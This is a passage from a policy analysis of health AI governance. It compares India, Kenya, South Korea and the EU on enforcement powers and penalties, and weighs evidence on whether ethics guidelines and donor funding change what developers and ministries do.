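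Recommendation 19 has neither. A five-person unit in each of India's 28 states and eight union territories would need 180 specialists who understand both health programmes and software, and companies can pay them more. Much richer governments have struggled with this. In the European survey, 21 of 50 countries had created new professional roles in AI and data science, according to ICT&health's *Only 8% of WHO Europe states have health AI strategies* (2025). Small states could share a unit, and a state with no unit could borrow reviewers from a medical college for each purchase.

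The ministry also wants regulators trained in AI. This training may be the best thing to fund first, because CDSCO already has legal power over diagnostic software, whereas a new AI unit can only advise. Inspectors who learn to ask for results by patient group can immediately use that power to refuse a licence.

Ten months is a short time to judge a strategy, and the EU has also moved slowly. Its experts published their guidelines in April 2019, and no one can be fined for breaching the high-risk duties with a medical device before August 2028. But for most of that time, a legislative proposal with dates in it allowed European companies and hospitals to prepare. A state health department could do the same on a small scale by choosing three of the 32 recommendations, naming an official for each and putting the cost in next year's budget.

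### Kenya and South Korea

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 closely follows the GDPR. Its Digital Health Act of 2023, which is also binding, created a Digital Health Agency and a national health information system. ICTworks' *Every African Country's National Digital Health Strategy in 2026* (2026) describes Kenya as the clearest example of a statute overtaking a policy, since the older policy formally has years left to run.

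Enforcement is weaker. Syed (2026), in *Enforcement Gaps in AI for Health Governance*, compares Kenya with Ghana and concludes that tight budgets, dependence on donors, overlapping mandates and poor coordination undermine enforcement in both. The comparison rests on policy documents and published research, not enforcement cases, but the dispute over American access to Kenyan health data fits its conclusion. Kenya had a data protection law and a commissioner when its government signed the access agreement, but it took a lawsuit to stop it. The petitioners could sue because they had a binding text to rely on, and WHO's guidance is not binding.

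South Korea's framework law on AI took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it puts heavier duties on systems that could do more harm, including medical devices, and it requires companies to manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records. But it bans no practices, and the highest fine is 30 million won (about €18,000). The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korea's device regulator does more to protect patients, because it can keep a product off the market. In 2025 it issued one of the first national guidelines on approving medical devices that use generative AI.

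A ministry buying the retinal tool would be safer in Korea, which has capable regulators but small fines, than in Kenya, which has strict rules but few people to apply them.

### Who can punish a breach

| Text | Who enforces it | Strongest penalty | For health AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO guidance, EU guidelines of 2019 | Nobody | None | |
| SAHI and ICMR guidelines | Nobody directly; an ethics committee can refuse a study | None | |
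| AI Act, high-risk duties | National market authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover | From August 2028 for medical devices |
| GDPR | National data protection authorities | €20 million or 4% of turnover | Now |
| India's Medical Devices Rules | CDSCO and state authorities | Loss of the licence; prosecution | Now |
| India's data protection law | Data Protection Board | 2.5 billion rupees | From May 2027 |
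| Kenya's data protection law | Data Protection Commissioner | 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower | Now |

Under European data law, regulators can penalise the kind of conduct the ethics texts describe. In September 2024, France's data protection authority fined the software company Cegedim Santé €800,000 for processing patients' records without authorisation. The company had treated the records as anonymous, but the authority found that people could be re-identified. WHO's experts had warned of this risk in 2021, but companies faced no penalty for ignoring the warning.

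A large fine has little effect if nobody checks for violations. If a company has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of paying €15 million, its expected cost is €15,000 a year, which is less than a single Korean fine. So having an agency that monitors AI use, as 12 European governments do, matters more than the size of the penalty.

### Whether guidelines change what developers do

There is little direct evidence on whether codes of ethics change developers' decisions, and most of it is discouraging. In a 2018 experiment, McNamara and colleagues asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers how they would handle a series of ethical dilemmas. Some first read the code of ethics of the ACM, the main professional society for computing, and their answers did not measurably differ from the others'. Reading a code once is a weak test, though, because a company that takes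 a code seriously also changes its reviews and deadlines.

Fehr and colleagues (2024) scored the public documentation of 14 AI products for radiology with European certificates in class IIb, probably the same class as the retinal tool. The documentation for the median product contained 29 per cent of the information they looked for, and details about training data and limits on use were often missing. Rohit Malpani, one of the researchers, was the lead writer of the WHO guidance that had called for this kind of openness three years earlier.

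Developers have improved on one point, the share of certified radiology products with peer-reviewed evidence behind them. In 2020, van Leeuwen and colleagues found such evidence for 36 of 100 products. Antonissen and colleagues found it for about two-thirds of 173 products in a follow-up published in 2025. The EU's stricter device regulation took effect between the two counts, and its demand for clinical evidence is a likelier cause than any ethics text. Companies had also had more time to publish.

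Adib and colleagues reach a similar view from the perspective of governments. They describe ethical principles as informal alternatives to regulation, and say that companies follow these principles unevenly and may set them aside when money is at stake. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues add that vague guidelines can delay legislation and that they allow ethics-washing, where an organisation appears ethical without acting differently.

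The EU's voluntary guidelines led to a binding law in a little over five years, which is the best evidence against the fear that such guidelines delay regulation. Buyers can also enforce guidelines through their tenders. Developers can ignore WHO's advice on testing unless a tender makes following it a condition of payment.

### Industry and donors

In April 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU's expert group, called the group's own guidelines ethics-washing. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but the published text called them "critical concerns". He blamed industry's influence in the group. The group's defenders could reply that companies know what is technically possible and that guidelines nobody will follow are useless. Both sides can cite the AI Act, in which legislators later banned social scoring, one of the uses on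 Metzinger's list.

Companies still have a place in national policy-making. Of the 36 governments in the European survey that had consulted outsiders about AI in health, 27 had heard from AI developers, 15 from patients' associations and eight from the general public. Some of this gap has an innocent explanation, since companies employ people to attend such meetings and patients' groups rely on volunteers. A ministry can correct for it cheaply by paying patients' representatives for their time and publishing every submission. A harder problem to fix, which Adib and colleagues also mention, is that technology companies recruit former regulators and have more expertise than the authorities that oversee them.

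In poorer countries, donors often have more influence than companies. The Science for Africa Foundation reports that private firms and foreign funders, including development agencies that pay for research on responsible AI, are increasingly present in Southern African AI. A ministry may find it hard to turn down a funder's tools when the same funder also provides its pilot and ethics workshop.

Supporters of donor funding reply that many useful services would not exist without it. In Uganda, the share of clinics reporting rose from about half to 68 per cent within 18 months of the introduction of a donor-supported text-message system, and the share that had run out of malaria drugs fell from 25 to 14 per cent. That comparison had no control group, and Abdi and colleagues list dependence on donors to pay for the messages as a weakness. They also found that the programmes that grew to national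 scale were led by governments and built into existing information systems.

Donors could pay for what ministries find hardest to fund, such as a grader who rechecks photographs, or an official who reviews AI purchases and doesn't report to the team that proposed them. Donors should give the ministry this money for at least as long as the tool's licence runs, so that the checks don't end while clinics are still using the software to send patients home.
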